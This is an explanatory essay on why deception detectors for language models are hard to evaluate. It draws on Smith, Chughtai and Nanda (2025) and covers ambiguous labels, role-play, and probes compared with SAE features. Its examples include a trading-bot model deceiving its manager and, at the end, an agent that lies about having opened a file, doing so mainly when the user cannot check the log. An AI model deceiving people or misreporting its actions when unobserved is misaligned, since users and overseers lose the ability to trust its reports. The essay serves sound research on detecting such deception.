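Every comparison of deception detectors assumes that the labels are right. GPT-4o labelled the responses in Yoo and Skapars' four datasets and called 38% of them ambiguous. The researchers removed these, which is reasonable when training a probe but makes the test easier. A probe that was right on 95% of the clear responses and guessed on the ambiguous ones would be about 78% accurate overall, if the ambiguous ones have right answers.

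Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to evaluate deception detectors. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome. To label an example, researchers therefore have to establish the model's aim as well as its belief.

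One difficulty is that misleading behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum playing dead misleads predators without thinking about what they believe, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent concludes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda suggest changing the situation to see whether the behaviour changes with it. For example, a dog that whines at the door to play outside may only have learned that whining gets it let out. That explanation becomes more likely if the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical.

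Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether the model is being deceptive. In the insider-trading tests, the model plays a trading bot with an elaborate background. It may be deceiving its manager, or it may be writing a character who deceives a manager, with no intention of misleading the real user. In another test, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction. The party game in *The Secret Agenda* has the same ambiguity.

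A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They think the first prompt may have changed the model's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie, and a deception detector should not flag it.

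They consider five ways round these problems and find all of them useful but incomplete.

| Approach | Advantage | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent | Falsehoods are easier to produce | Researchers still need to know what the model believes and how to treat fiction |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | The model sometimes states its intent outright | Unstated deception gets the label "honest" |
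| Train a belief into the model | Researchers know which belief they tried to instil | The training may change what the model says but not what it believes |
| Study behaviour outside constructed tests | Actions can contradict words | The behaviour may have many other explanations |
| Train on simple lies and hope that the detector generalises | Examples are plentiful | Nobody can check it without examples of strategic deception |

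They also question whether there must be anything for a detector to find. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play a discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without an internal feature for it. They don't think language models work quite this way, but they expect simpler kinds of deception to come from separate mechanisms. In that case, finding no general deception feature would be a correct result.

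Uncertain labels can also make probes look better than features. Suppose a dataset has 100 honest responses and 100 labelled "deceptive", of which 40 are real attempts to deceive and 60 are role-play. A perfect feature for strategic deception is active on only the 40, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.4 + 1) = 0.70. A probe trained on the same labels can learn to flag the role-play too and reach 1.0. The 0.30 gap would make it look as if the SAE had failed to learn deception, even though the feature was right and the probe had learned the labellers' mistake.

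Tests in which a model acts as well as speaks could reduce this risk. If an agent reads a file and then tells the user it never opened it, the agent's log gives researchers some evidence of what it knew apart from its own words. Researchers could also vary whether the user can see the log. An agent that lies only when the user can't check is more likely to be acting on what the user will believe, so its responses would make better labels for comparing features with probes.
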